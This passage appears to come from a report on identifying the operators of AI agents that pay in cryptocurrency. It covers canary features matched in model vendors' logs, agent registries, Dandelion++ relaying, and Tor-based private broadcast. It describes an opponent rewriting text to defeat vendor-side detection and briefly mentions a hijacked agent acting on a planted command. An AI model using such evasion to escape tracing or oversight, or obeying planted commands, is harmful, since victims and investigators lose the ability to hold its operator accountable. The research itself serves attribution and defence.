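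For such operators, Chocron and colleagues use features of meaning or form, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many sessions contain an angry caller, so a single feature is not enough to identify anyone. The investigator therefore picks several at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret, and the vendor looks for sessions that contain most of them. In the tests below, the researchers planted five features. They counted a session as a match if a detector found at least three of the five in a conversation, or at least four in a web page or hacking task.

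| What the agent was reading | Marked items found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked items matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The opponent doing the targeted rewriting knew the full list of possible features but not which five the investigator had chosen, and it defeated the method in most conversations. With nine planted features, the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked conversations after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also removed 28% of the named people, places and organisations from the messages, leaving the agent with less information to work with. In another test, the opponent discarded anything that looked marked. To escape a strict search this way, it had to discard 84% of ordinary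 conversations or 46% of ordinary web pages.

The false matches deserve more attention than the high detection rates. At the strict setting for conversations, the vendor found 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of unmarked ones. If 10,000 conversations were in progress during the time window, about 20 unrelated ones would match. Marking a second conversation with a fresh choice of features would cut the expected number of accounts that match both times by accident to 10,000 × 0.002² = 0.04. However, the chance of finding the right session both times would fall to 0.79², or about 62%. This assumes the two searches are independent and each account has one conversation at a time. A business account with several thousand conversations in progress would match by accident almost every time.

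Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list of candidates for review and want vendors to set thresholds according to the harm a false match could do. Their tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not a vendor's live logs. The marked examples for web pages and hacking tasks were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

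A match identifies a vendor account, which may not belong to the operator. An agent platform may buy access to a model for all its customers under one account, just as one RPC provider sends transactions for many wallets. The method also needs an agent that is still active and content that the agent will read later, so it can't trace last month's $25 payment.

It still works least well when the operator runs a model on its own machines. Chocron and colleagues expect most capable agents to use a vendor's model because that is cheaper and easier than running one, and they cite malicious operators who used vendors' models. An operator who mainly wants to avoid being found may decide differently, and writing weekly reports on freight prices doesn't require the best model available.

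### What voluntary registration adds

An operator can also identify its agent in advance. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible ledgers, and its registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each registered agent receives a token that belongs to a wallet. The token can link to a file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the web addresses of its services. The owner can declare a wallet for the agent's income, but the registry accepts a new wallet only after the owner proves control of it with a signature.

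A registry entry can replace an investigator's guesswork about which address belongs to which agent. A working web address is also useful, because the company that hosts the service may know who its customer is. But the registry records a wallet as the owner and doesn't require a legal name, so an operator can register and stay anonymous.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examines every registration up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC), a ledger compatible with Ethereum.

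| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid registration file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file and at least one live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents owned by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations, or 7%, had both a valid file and a live service. On BSC, five in six agents had a valid file but hardly any had a working service, so a valid file may mean little. On Ethereum, nearly half of all agents were registered in batches, with up to 182 in a single transaction. The study concludes that most registrations are placeholders. Some of the registrations without a live service may still have agents behind them, since a buyer such as the freight agent might work well without offering any service of its own. But an investigator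 would usually find little to follow up.

The earliest registrations were in a worse state. In *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, 2,144 of the first 10,000 agents had a link to a file, and only 72 of those links led to a file the researcher's software could read. The tokens can also change owners, and the dataset contains transfers of 1,816 of these agents within about two weeks. An investigator would therefore have to check the ledger's record of who owned the agent at the time of the act.

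Payments are also hard to connect to registered agents. Several agents may declare the same wallet, and the declared wallet is meant for receiving money. The freight agent's operator could therefore register the agent but pay for data from an address that isn't in the registry.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a stronger link between an agent and a person. A responsible human would sign a statement authorising the agent to act for a limited time and within set permissions. Others could check the signature before dealing with the agent, and the human could not easily deny the authorisation later. The design has formal security arguments but is not in use. It also relies on the human's existing online identity, which the paper allows to be an identifier created from a public key. In that case, the signature would lead from one pseudonym to another.

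Jiang proposes linking verified identities to ledger transactions in tiers. Larger payments would require more checks, while smaller ones could stay pseudonymous. A $25 payment for a file would probably fall in the lowest tier, even though the file led to a $40,000 loss. In any voluntary scheme, the operators most willing to sign or register are probably those a victim could have found anyway.

### Comparing the evidence

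| Evidence | What it identifies | Who must cooperate to reach a name | When someone must collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address from network traffic | A connection or machine at one moment | Whoever recorded the traffic, then the internet provider, hosting company or VPN service | While the payment spreads |
| Wallet address, registered or not | The holder of a key | An exchange or wallet company, unless the owner has published a truthful name | At any time for the ledger, but before the company deletes its customer file |
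| Match in a model vendor's logs | An account at the vendor | An authorised investigator and the vendor | While the agent is still active |

The wallet is the only one of these leads that the haulage company can follow without relying on someone else's preparation or waiting for the agent to act again. The company can study the ledger today, find the address that funds the agent and ask a court to order the business behind that address to name its customer. A canary might confirm the answer the next time the agent buys data.

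If the wallet company, the hosting company and the model vendor all named the consultancy, the case would be much stronger than with any one record, because independent records are unlikely to all be wrong. But the records might not be independent. A freelance developer who set up the agent might have opened all three accounts, and every record would then list the developer.

The records left by a hijacked agent would also all point to the consultancy. An investigator would be most likely to find evidence of the hijacking in the vendor's log, because it contains the text the agent sent to its model as well as the account. With lawful access, the investigator could look there for the planted command and see whether it came from the operator's instructions or from a page the agent had read.

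## How stem-and-fluff relaying hides a transaction's origin

A listener on the Bitcoin network can guess where a transaction started because it spreads outward from its sender in every direction. With stem-and-fluff relaying, the transaction first travels from node to node along a single path, the stem. A node further along the path then spreads it to the whole network, which is the fluff. A listener who traces the spread back to its centre therefore finds that later node instead of the sender.

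### One path first, then everyone

Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues proposed a design of this kind for Bitcoin in 2017. They called it Dandelion because the path and the burst at its end resemble a dandelion's seed head. It works as follows:

1. The sender's node passes the transaction to one peer and to nobody else.
2. That peer makes a weighted random choice. With probability q, it passes the transaction to one peer of its own. Otherwise it spreads the transaction to all its peers by diffusion, Bitcoin's ordinary relay rule.
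3. Each further node on the stem makes the same choice, until one of them spreads the transaction.

If q is the chance that the stem continues at each hop, the average stem has 1/(1 − q) hops, or ten if q is 0.9. The Dandelion papers instead use q for the chance that the stem ends.

An observer with a spy node on the stem learns which peer handed over the transaction, and when. The observer can't tell whether that peer created the transaction or only passed it on, because the message looks the same either way. The time helps little unless the observer knows when the transaction was first sent. Observers may also work out which node began the fluff phase, and Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues assume that they always can. Identifying that node doesn't directly expose the sender, because the sender's node always passes its own transaction to a peer first.

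### What an observer with 20% of the nodes can find out

Suppose one node in five is a spy and q is 0.9. The sender's first peer is a spy with probability 0.2. For the stem to get past that peer, the peer must be honest (0.8) and must pass the transaction on (0.9), which happens with probability 0.72. The chance that at least one spy sees the stem is therefore

0.2 + 0.72 × 0.2 + 0.72² × 0.2 + … = 0.2/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.71.

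The peer that handed the transaction to the first spy is the true origin only if the sender happened to pick a spy as its first peer. Among the stems that a spy sees, this is true of 0.2/0.71, or about 28%. Other values of q give a different balance:

| q | Average stem (hops) | Stems a spy sees | Of those, handed over by the true origin | Origins named correctly, out of all transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
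| 0 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 56% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 71% | 28% | 20% |

The last column is the observer's recall, which doesn't depend on the length of the stem. A longer stem is more likely to pass through a spy, but each accusation is then less certain because the peer before the first spy is less likely to be the sender. These two effects cancel exactly. Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues proved that no method of guessing achieves a higher recall against Dandelion than the spies' share of the network. No relay rule can reduce recall below that share, so Dandelion is optimal by this measure.

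Dandelion hides origins better than ordinary relaying, but the improvement is limited. In Naumenko and colleagues' simulation of diffusion, spies making up 30% of reachable nodes found 52% of origins. The same share of spies found 30% of origins against Dandelion.

### Why all transactions share one path

In Dandelion, the stems of all transactions run along the same line of nodes, which the observer is not supposed to know. Suppose five honest nodes stand in a row between two spies, and each sends one transaction. All five transactions travel down the row, and the second spy receives them all from the last node, so it cannot tell from this which node created which transaction.

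An observer who doesn't know the other four nodes can do little better than name the last node as the source of all five transactions. One of those accusations is right, so recall is 1/5. The last node's precision is also 1/5, and the other four nodes count as zero, so average precision is 1/25. An observer who knows the row can instead assign one transaction to each node at random. On average, one of the five guesses is still right, so recall stays at 1/5, but each node is now accused only once, and average precision rises to 1/5.

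The same gap appears in the general results. If p is the spies' share of all nodes, an observer who knows the line can achieve a precision of about p. For an observer who doesn't, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues proved an upper limit of roughly

2p²/(1 − p) · ln(2/p).

With 5% spies, this comes to 1.9%, well below the 5% that a known line would allow. But above about 17% spies, the formula gives a value above p, which precision can't exceed anyway, so in this simplified form the guarantee adds nothing in the example with 20% spies.

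When each transaction takes its own random path, it has fewer others to hide among at each spy. If 20% of nodes are spies, the observer's precision would be at least 14% under this scheme, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4% for any relay rule.

Keeping the line secret is difficult. If a transaction passes one spy and enters the fluff before it reaches the next, an observer who can locate where the fluff started learns one of the nodes between the two spies. Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues calculated that the Bitcoin network of 2017 would have had to build a new line about every nine minutes to stop an observer with 1,000 spies from learning more than 40% of the hidden nodes. They also acknowledged that tens of thousands of spies would overwhelm the scheme.

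### What Dandelion++ changed

Dandelion's guarantees assume that each node sends only one transaction, that spies relay transactions as the rules require, and that every node runs Dandelion. *Dandelion++* (Fanti, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) showed how an observer could benefit when any of these assumptions fails, and revised the design.

| Assumption in Dandelion | What can happen if it is false | Change in Dandelion++ |
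|---|---|---|
| Each node sends one transaction | Several transactions on different paths form a pattern that points to the sender | Each node keeps its routes fixed for about ten minutes |
| Spies follow the rules | Spies drop transactions or lie to attract connections | Relays set timers and choose stem peers at random |
| Every node runs Dandelion | Nodes that look for compatible peers mostly find spies | Nodes ignore whether a peer supports the scheme |

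Repeated transactions are the most relevant case for a busy agent. If each one takes a new random path, the spies receive them at different points, and the mix of points depends on where the sender is. An observer who knows the network can simulate the mix for every node and look for the one closest to what the spies saw. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, 30% of them spies, ten transactions per node raised recall above 0.8.

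Under Dandelion++, a node sends all its own transactions to the same peer for ten minutes, until the routes change. During that period, each relay also keeps the same choice of where to send transactions from each neighbour, and of whether to pass stem transactions on or spread them. All the payments a node makes in that period therefore follow a single route, so an observer gains little from seeing more than one.

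Each node also picks two of its outgoing peers at random as possible next steps, so the average node has two neighbours ahead of it on the stems and two behind. Many paths can then connect a sender to a spy. Fanti and colleagues simulated a network of 50 nodes, 15% of them spies. Learning the connections between nodes raised an observer's precision by 0.12 when the stems formed a single line, but by only 0.06 when each node had two onward peers.

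Using two onward peers loses this advantage if the observer knows every node's routing choices as well as the connections, and is then slightly worse than using a line. A sender's transactions also all follow the same route until the routes change, which may help an observer link them to each other. Fanti and colleagues recommend the line to designers who care most about preventing such links.

A spy that receives a stem transaction can refuse to pass it on. In case this happens, Dandelion++ has each relay start a random timer. If the timer runs out before the transaction comes back through ordinary relaying, the relay spreads it. Any node that has held the transaction is about equally likely to be the first to spread it this way, so seeing which node does reveals little about the sender.

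Spies can also open connections to every node, a tactic that worked well against older versions of Bitcoin. It helps them less here because honest nodes send stem transactions only over connections they opened themselves, but the extra connections still reveal something about the fluff. In simulations with 10% spies and an average stem of two hops, connecting to every honest node raised precision by about 0.2. Fanti and colleagues advise a q of at least 0.8, which kept the increase to about 0.1.

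Dandelion++ nodes choose peers for stem transactions without asking whether they support the scheme. If nodes sent these transactions only to peers that claimed support, then while few honest nodes had adopted the scheme, most of those peers would be spies and recall would approach 1. A peer that doesn't support Dandelion++ spreads the transaction at once, but the transaction has still moved one hop from the sender.

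With all these changes, Fanti and colleagues proved that precision stays on the order of p² · log(1/p) however many transactions nodes send, even if the observer can tell which ones share a sender. The proof requires that the observer doesn't know the network of stems and that each relay sends transactions from different neighbours to different peers. If either condition fails, precision can rise to the order of p. These results describe how precision grows with the number of spies but don't give its exact value.

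### The test on the live Bitcoin network

Fanti and colleagues also changed about 500 lines of Bitcoin Core and ran the modified software on 30 nodes in ten regions of Amazon's cloud. They connected the nodes to the real Bitcoin network and measured how long the nodes' transactions took to spread.

In a first trial with the nodes in a chain, each extra hop added about 0.3 seconds, so a ten-hop stem adds about three seconds. In the main trial, transactions with longer stems took somewhat longer to reach the first 10% of the network. From that point, they spread to half the network at about the same speed as those with shorter stems.

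The test showed that the modified nodes could work alongside ordinary ones with a modest loss of speed. It didn't measure anonymity, because nobody tried to identify the senders as an observer would. The evidence that Dandelion++ hides origins therefore comes from proofs and simulations.

### Mass tracing and targeted tracing

Dandelion++ is designed to stop an observer from identifying large numbers of users at once. The Dandelion++ paper says that the protocol won't stop targeted attacks, and its threat model excludes internet providers and other observers who control the connections between nodes. No relay rule can protect a node if such an observer controls all of its connections.

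*BIP 156* (Denby, Miller and colleagues, 2017) is the formal proposal to add the scheme to Bitcoin. It gives users the same warning, describing the guarantees as probabilistic and advising anyone worried about targeted tracing to keep using Tor.

The haulage company wants to find one operator, but its search would not be targeted in this sense, because it doesn't know whose connection to watch. It would depend on records from someone who had been listening to the whole network, and Dandelion++ is meant to weaken that kind of evidence. With 20% spies and an average stem of ten hops, there is a 71% chance that the records contain the stem of the agent's $25 payment. If they do, there is a 28% chance that the peer they point to is the consultancy's node.

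An agent that pays all day from one address would be less well protected, though this is inferred from the design and no study has tested it. Its node picks new stem peers from its outgoing connections about every ten minutes. If it has eight outgoing connections and 20% of all nodes are spies, the chance that at least one of the eight is a spy is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. As the routes change, that spy would probably receive payments directly from the agent's node several times. Any other single node would relay the agent's payments to the spy much less often, so the agent's node would stand out. The proof for repeated transactions doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the routes stay the same.

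### Measuring doubt with entropy

Sharma, Gosain and Diaz (2022), in *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies*, reached a much less favourable verdict on both designs. For each transaction that a spy intercepts, they calculate the probability that each honest node is the origin. They then compute the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the observer still is:

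H = −Σ Pᵢ · log₂ Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that node i is the origin. The unit is the bit. An entropy of zero means that the observer is certain, and b bits represent as much doubt as 2ᵇ equally likely candidates.

For example, suppose eight honest nodes stand between two spies on a Dandelion line that the observer knows, and q is 0.9. A transaction from the node next to the second spy always reaches that spy. A transaction from the next node back reaches the spy with probability 0.9, and one from the farthest node with probability 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If the observer initially considers all eight nodes equally likely to be the origin, then once the transaction reaches the second spy, the probability that a given node sent it ranges from 17.6% for the nearest to 8.4% for the farthest. The entropy of this distribution is 2.96 bits, slightly less than the 3 bits for eight equally likely nodes.

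Sharma and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 nodes with q at 0.9 and placed the spies at random a thousand times.

| | Dandelion | Dandelion++ |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy with 1% spies | 5 bits (32 candidates) | 7 bits (128 candidates) |
| Median entropy with 20% spies | Under 3 bits (8 candidates) | About 5 bits (32 candidates) |
| Transactions intercepted with 20% spies | 71.5% | Over 66% |

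The 71.5% figure agrees with the calculation above. Dandelion++ does better than Dandelion, but 32 candidates are few in a network with 800 honest nodes. These are medians, and some transactions have no protection.

Adding nodes to the network doesn't hide a transaction's origin any better. When Sharma and colleagues enlarged the network to as many as 5,000 nodes and kept the spies at 1%, the entropy stayed about the same. A transaction from a node 35 hops away from a spy has only about a 3% chance of reaching that spy, so distant nodes are rarely plausible origins. Another spy in between would rule them out completely.

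An observer who sees all network traffic defeats both schemes, because nodes pass on a stem transaction soon after receiving it. A node that sends one without having just received one must be the origin. Sharma and colleagues argue that protection against such an observer requires nodes to mix and delay their messages. Their coauthor Diaz is affiliated with Nym Technologies, which develops a network that does this, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But the simulator's code is public, and at least the interception rate is easy to verify by hand.

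### Why entropy and precision give different verdicts

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team assumes the observer knows. Dandelion's best guarantees require a secret line, whereas Sharma and colleagues give the observer a complete map of the stems. The difference is large. In the example with 20% spies, an observer without a map has one strong suspect, the peer that handed over the transaction, with a probability of 28%. The remaining 72% is spread over about 799 other honest nodes. The entropy is then

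−0.28 · log₂ 0.28 − 0.72 · log₂(0.72/799) ≈ 7.8 bits,

compared with under 3 bits for an observer with a map. The 7.8 is slightly too high, because the observer knows the spies' own neighbours and could rule some of them out.

It is unclear whether an observer could obtain the map. Sharma and colleagues recovered more than 98.5% of a simulated Dandelion++ network by sending 100 transactions to each honest node and recording which nodes began the fluff. But in their model, each relay makes a fresh choice for every transaction. Under the published rules of Dandelion++, transactions that enter a node over the same connection follow the same route and end their stem at the same node until the routes change, so the hundredth transaction would reveal no more than the first. This kind of probing would work better against BIP 156, which fixes the routes but has each relay choose at random, for each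 transaction, whether to pass it along the stem or spread it.

The two teams also judge their results against different standards. Fanti and colleagues call Dandelion++ nearly optimal because an attacker's precision against it is close to the lowest that any relay rule could achieve. Sharma and colleagues compare the number of candidates with the number of honest nodes. Both teams can be right, since even the best possible relay rule may give poor anonymity.

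A court would want the probability that a particular node was the origin, which neither precision nor entropy gives. Precision is an average over a whole network, and entropy can be high even when there is a strong suspect. The 7.8 bits above suggest about 220 equally likely candidates, yet one node has a 28% probability of being the origin. That probability matters most to the haulage company. It would justify looking for further evidence about the consultancy, but not accusing it.

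### Where stem-and-fluff relaying runs today

Monero's developers added Dandelion++ in 2020. ErCiccione announced the change in April in *Another privacy-enhancing technology added to Monero* (2020), and noted that a node benefits only if it communicates with others that support the scheme. Dandelion++ became part of a regular release in May (ErCiccione and selsta, *Monero 0.16.0.0 'Nitrogen Nebula' released*, 2020). Monero still used it in July 2026, according to *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (2026).

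The real network differs from the one in the proofs, which assume that nodes choose their peers uniformly at random. *Monero Peer-to-peer Network Topology Analysis* (2025) found a densely connected core surrounded by a sparser periphery. Stems probably pass through the core more often than through other nodes, so spies there would see more stems than the same number of spies spread evenly across the network. In *Charting the Uncharted*, Gao, Piškorec and colleagues (2025) developed a way to infer which Monero nodes are connected from the lists of peers they exchange. Knowing the connections narrows down the possible stem paths, because each node picks its stem peers from its outgoing connections, but it doesn't reveal the actual paths. The group of suspected spy nodes using LionLink's addresses also shows that the threat to Monero's users is more than theoretical.

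Grin and Beam also use Dandelion++, though Grin's documentation describes its version as simplified. Both are based on Mimblewimble, a ledger design that encrypts amounts and can merge several transactions into one. Their nodes merge transactions during the stem, before most of the network has seen them separately.

Tabatabaee, Nicer and colleagues (2021), in *One Bad Apple Spoils the Bunch*, examined Beam's code as of February 2021. A Beam node continued the stem with probability 0.9 and picked a random peer for each transaction. This resembles the routing that Fanti and colleagues had found vulnerable when one node sends many transactions, though merging transactions may make the weakness harder to exploit. Tabatabaee and colleagues also found that combining stems with merging creates a new weakness, through which malicious nodes making up 10% of the network could keep more than 45% of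 all transactions off the ledger.

*CHIP 2025-01* (2025) proposes Dandelion++ for Bitcoin Cash, a ledger that split from Bitcoin. Ethereum researchers explored using Dandelion++ to hide validators. According to *Ethereum consensus layer validator anonymity using Dandelion++ and RLN conclusion*, the extra steps needed for adequate protection would add several seconds of delay.

Stem-and-fluff relaying would currently make little difference for most AI agents. Most x402 payments go through Base and Solana, whose documentation describes no public relaying of waiting transactions, so there is no public pattern of spread to hide.

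### Why Bitcoin Core did not adopt it

BIP 156 proposed that Bitcoin adopt a version with two onward peers, a 10% chance of ending the stem at each hop, and new routes every ten minutes on average. *Dandelion transaction relay (BIP 156)* (MarcoFalke, 2018) proposed code for Bitcoin Core in August 2018. Its reviewers were mainly concerned that attackers might overload nodes with stem transactions.

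Bitcoin Core rejects a transaction that conflicts with one already in its mempool unless the new one meets strict conditions, such as paying a higher fee. A stem transaction can't go into the mempool, because other nodes could then detect it. But if a node relays stem transactions without such checks, an attacker could waste its resources by sending it thousands that conflict with each other. At most one of them could reach the ledger, so the attacker would pay at most one fee.

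BIP 156 therefore adds a second store for stem transactions, the stempool. The developer sdaftuar worried that if a node used one stempool for all its peers, an attacker might be able to probe it and learn the routes that Dandelion is meant to hide. A separate stempool for each incoming peer would avoid the leak but seemed to require a lot of extra work from every node. In *What is the tradeoff between privacy and implementation complexity of Dandelion (BIP156)*, sdaftuar (2018) asked whether such limited privacy benefits justified the complexity, or whether developers should spend their effort elsewhere.

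Another reviewer asked about unreachable nodes, which accept no incoming connections and make up most of the network. Under BIP 156, a node relays only the stem transactions it receives from incoming peers, so the only stem transactions an unreachable node sends are its own. If it chooses a spy as its stem peer, and the observer running the spy knows that the node is unreachable, the observer can be certain that the transaction originated there. The observer's recall would be no higher for unreachable nodes than for others, but these nodes would lose the plausible deniability that the stem is supposed to provide.

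MarcoFalke closed the proposal in July 2019. The stated reason was that it was hard to support everything wallets do without exposing nodes to overload. Wallets can, for instance, replace a waiting transaction with one that pays a higher fee, or speed it up by attaching a second transaction to it. In *Reject 156 (expired)* (2020), ysangkok asked to have BIP 156 marked as rejected because it had expired and developers could not implement it safely. In a quick search of six other Bitcoin programs, ysangkok found none that used it. The change went through in August 2020, and BIP 156 now has the status "Closed".

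MarcoFalke had suggested a simpler first step in which a wallet sends its transaction to one peer and that peer spreads it immediately. Nodes would need no protection against overload, because they would never pass on other people's stem transactions. This is the q = 0 case in the table above. If 20% of nodes were spies, an observer would still identify 20% of origins correctly, the same as with a stem of ten hops. But a spy that received a transaction directly from the wallet would know for certain who had sent it.

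## Sending transactions through Tor or I2P

A stem leaves an observer unsure which node created a transaction, but the sender's first peer still receives the sender's IP address. The Tor and I2P networks hide the address itself. In Tor, the user's software chooses a path through three relays, which are computers that pass on traffic for others (Biryukov and Pustogarov, *Bitcoin over Tor isn't a good idea*, 2014). The software agrees on a separate key with each relay and encrypts every message in three layers. Each relay removes one layer and can identify only the machines immediately before and after it. The first relay therefore receives the user's IP address but not the destination, and the last receives the destination but not the user's address. I2P works on a similar principle but mainly carries traffic between its own users.

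A Bitcoin node can use Tor to reach two kinds of peer. It reaches an ordinary peer through an exit, the last relay on the path, so the peer sees the exit's IP address rather than the node's. Other peers are inside Tor and are reached at an onion address. The node and the peer each build a path to a relay in the middle, and neither learns the other's IP address.

Tor hides the sender's IP address even from a spy that receives every payment, whereas the protection from a stem depends on how many of the sender's peers are spies. But Tor relays don't delay messages, so an observer who watches both ends of a path can use timing to match the traffic entering it with the traffic leaving it.

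Suppose one observer runs the first relay for 5% of Tor users and also runs 20% of Bitcoin nodes. The observer's chance of seeing both ends of a given payment is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%. But the risk is very uneven, because Tor users keep the same first relays for months. In this simplified example, 95% of users are safe from the observer during that time. An agent in the other 5% is exposed each time it sends a payment through one of the observer's Bitcoin nodes. After 20 payments, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

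### Bitcoin Core's private broadcast

Bitcoin Core normally announces a user's own transaction to all the peers it exchanges transactions with. Version 31.0, which BeInCrypto's *Bitcoin Core Developers Find Privacy Bug That Can Leak User IP Addresses* dates to April 2026, added an option called private broadcast. It grew out of vasild's proposal in *Broadcast own transactions only via short-lived Tor or I2P connections* (2024). With this option on, the node opens short-lived connections just to send the user's transaction, either to peers inside Tor or I2P or to ordinary peers through Tor. Those peers then spread the transaction in the usual way.

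According to the release notes for Bitcoin Core 31.0, recipients never learn the sender's IP address, so they can't work out its location, and they can't link two otherwise unrelated transactions from one sender, because each transaction has its own connection. Separate connections prevent linking only at the network level, so if the freight agent always pays from the same address, anyone can still link its payments on the ledger.

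The design resembles MarcoFalke's simpler alternative to Dandelion, but it hides the sender's IP address even from a spy that receives the transaction directly. It also defeats the first-spy estimator, which would mistake an unrelated node that received the transaction for its source.

The option is off by default and covers only transactions submitted with `sendrawtransaction`, a command for sending transactions that other software has already signed. In version 31.0, private broadcast did not apply to the built-in wallet's own commands for sending money. In *wallet* (2026), w0xlt proposed extending it to those commands.

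An agent's operator could therefore turn on the option and still get no protection if the agent pays through the node's built-in wallet. If the agent uses an RPC provider, private broadcast on the provider's nodes would hide only the provider, and the provider would still see the agent's connection. Both points are inferences from how the option works.

### What recipients can still learn

Private broadcast hides who sent a transaction, but anyone who receives a transaction over a private broadcast connection can be certain that somebody chose to send it that way, as andrewtoth noted in *net* (2026). An observer with many spy nodes could compile a list of these transactions. The proposed remedy is for every node that can reach Tor or I2P to open decoy connections at random, about once every three hours. A thousand such nodes would open about 8,000 decoy connections a day.

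In May 2026 developers also discussed whether private broadcast should stop using Tor exits and connect only to peers inside Tor and I2P. In *private broadcast* (2026), mzumsande argued for keeping the exits. If every privately broadcast payment first appeared at a peer inside Tor, a listener connected to all reachable nodes could tell which network it came from and combine that with ledger analysis. The developer willcl-ark agreed and did not want to give anyone a reason to flood Bitcoin's Tor peers with spy nodes.

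### The flaw disclosed in June 2026

Within about two months of the release, developers found a flaw in private broadcast that could reveal the sender's IP address to a peer. Bitcoin Core disclosed it in June 2026. When a node contacts a peer that supports the newer, encrypted version of Bitcoin's message protocol, it tries that version first and falls back on the older one if that fails. With private broadcast, the first attempt went through Tor, but the second went directly over the internet.

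A node could leak its IP address only if it ran version 31.0 with private broadcast switched on, had access to Tor, and could also connect directly to ordinary peers. Connections to peers inside Tor or I2P never leaked an IP address. The developers considered the failure unlikely with an honest peer, so the main danger was a malicious peer causing it on purpose. Their notice mentions no such attack.

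People who sent money with the wallet commands were outside the flaw only because private broadcast had never covered them.

A leak of this kind would give an investigator much better evidence than a first-spy estimate. The node opened private broadcast connections to send its own transactions, so a peer that saw the IP address behind one would have had both the transaction and its source.

vasild published a code change in *net* (2026) on 29 May. It makes the second attempt use Tor as well, and adds a check meant to block any direct private broadcast connection in case of future mistakes. It also adds an automatic test that fails on the old code. Bitcoin Core 31.1 contained the fix.

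### Earlier risks of using Bitcoin over Tor

Developers recommended Tor to Bitcoin users long before private broadcast existed. In a 2015 paper, Biryukov and Pustogarov found that using Bitcoin over Tor created risks that neither network had alone.

When Biryukov and Pustogarov studied Bitcoin over Tor, Bitcoin nodes banned a misbehaving IP address for 24 hours. Many Tor users share one exit, so one user's misbehaviour could block the rest. An attacker could use these bans to make nodes reject every exit except its own. Biryukov and Pustogarov estimated that someone with 1% to 3% of Tor's exit capacity and 1,000 to 1,500 Bitcoin nodes could control the connections of everyone using Bitcoin over Tor, for less than $2,500 a month. The attacker could then link one user's payments from different addresses, delay or block payments, and decide which blocks the user saw.

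They also found a way to recognise a node by its stored list of peer addresses. If someone used Bitcoin over Tor and later connected without it, the list could reveal their IP address. The researchers checked their findings on the live Bitcoin and Tor networks, tracking only their own clients.

Bitcoin Core no longer bans misbehaving addresses automatically, and rejects them only when it is short of room for incoming connections. Private broadcast uses Tor only to send transactions, so a node can keep receiving blocks over ordinary connections, and an attacker at a Tor exit can't control the node's view of the ledger. Private broadcast also opens a new connection for each transaction, so any one peer has fewer transactions to link together.

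Bitcoin Core's developers still warn, in their June 2026 notice, that a node is easier to surround with fake peers if it sends all its ordinary traffic through Tor exits. The idea of recognising a node by its peer addresses has also returned in a new form. Bitcoin Optech (2025) reports on research by Daniela Brozzoni and a developer called Naiyoma into identifying the same node on several networks from the address messages it sends. A match could connect the node's onion address with its IP address, but it doesn't reveal who made a payment.

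### Monero over Tor

Monero nodes can combine Tor with Dandelion++. *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, published in July 2026, shows how this combination can expose a sender. The study assumes an active observer who runs Monero nodes inside Tor and some of Tor's relays, but can't break Tor's encryption or get into the sender's computer.

By default, a Monero node with peers inside Tor sends those peers only the transactions it created itself, and passes other people's transactions to public peers. The operator of a peer inside Tor that receives a transaction from the node therefore knows that the node created it. BIP 156 had a similar problem with unreachable nodes, because any stem transaction they sent had to be their own.

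Monero has two defences against passive observers. Its nodes send dummy traffic to their chosen Tor peers at irregular intervals, and those peers wait an average of 22.5 seconds before passing a transaction to the public network. These measures do little against an observer who is one of the chosen peers.

Such an observer still knows the sender only by an identifier inside Tor. To find the IP address, the observer must also run the first relay on the sender's path and combine data from the relay with data from the Monero node. In tests over the live Tor network, this method linked the identifier to the IP address in 93.8% of attempts on nodes that accept connections through Tor and 91.4% on nodes that don't, with no false matches.

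The researchers had set their target nodes to use their own relay first, however. A real observer would have to wait for the target to choose one of its relays, and the researchers estimated how likely that is:

| Relays the observer runs | Target accepts connections through Tor | Target does not |
|---|---|---|
| 179 | 12% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 27% |

The chance of finding the IP address of a target that accepts no connections is then about 25% (0.27 × 0.914) with a thousand relays, and about 5% with 179. The chance would be lower for any particular payment, because the observer's Monero nodes must also be among the peers that receive that payment.

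The team tested the stages separately and only on its own nodes, some on Monero's main network and others on its test network. No single experiment traced an unknown sender's payment to an IP address. The team presents the result as proof that the attack is feasible and doesn't claim that it would expose every Monero transaction sent over Tor. The attack also doesn't apply to nodes that use Tor only to reach public peers.

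The network's small size helps the observer. The researchers counted fewer than 200 active Monero nodes that accept connections inside Tor, while they model an observer with 5,000 onion addresses. Willcl-ark worries about the same kind of imbalance in Bitcoin, with spies flooding its Tor peers.

The paper's main proposal is to extend Dandelion++ to Monero's connections inside Tor. Nodes would then send other people's transactions over these connections as well as their own, so a peer could no longer tell which transactions were the node's own. The paper also suggests that nodes check new peer addresses and peers' claims about the length of the ledger, though it describes these checks as probably insufficient on their own. Two further changes would limit how often nodes advertise their own onion addresses and how often peers can send certain routine messages.

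### Why origin evidence needs a date

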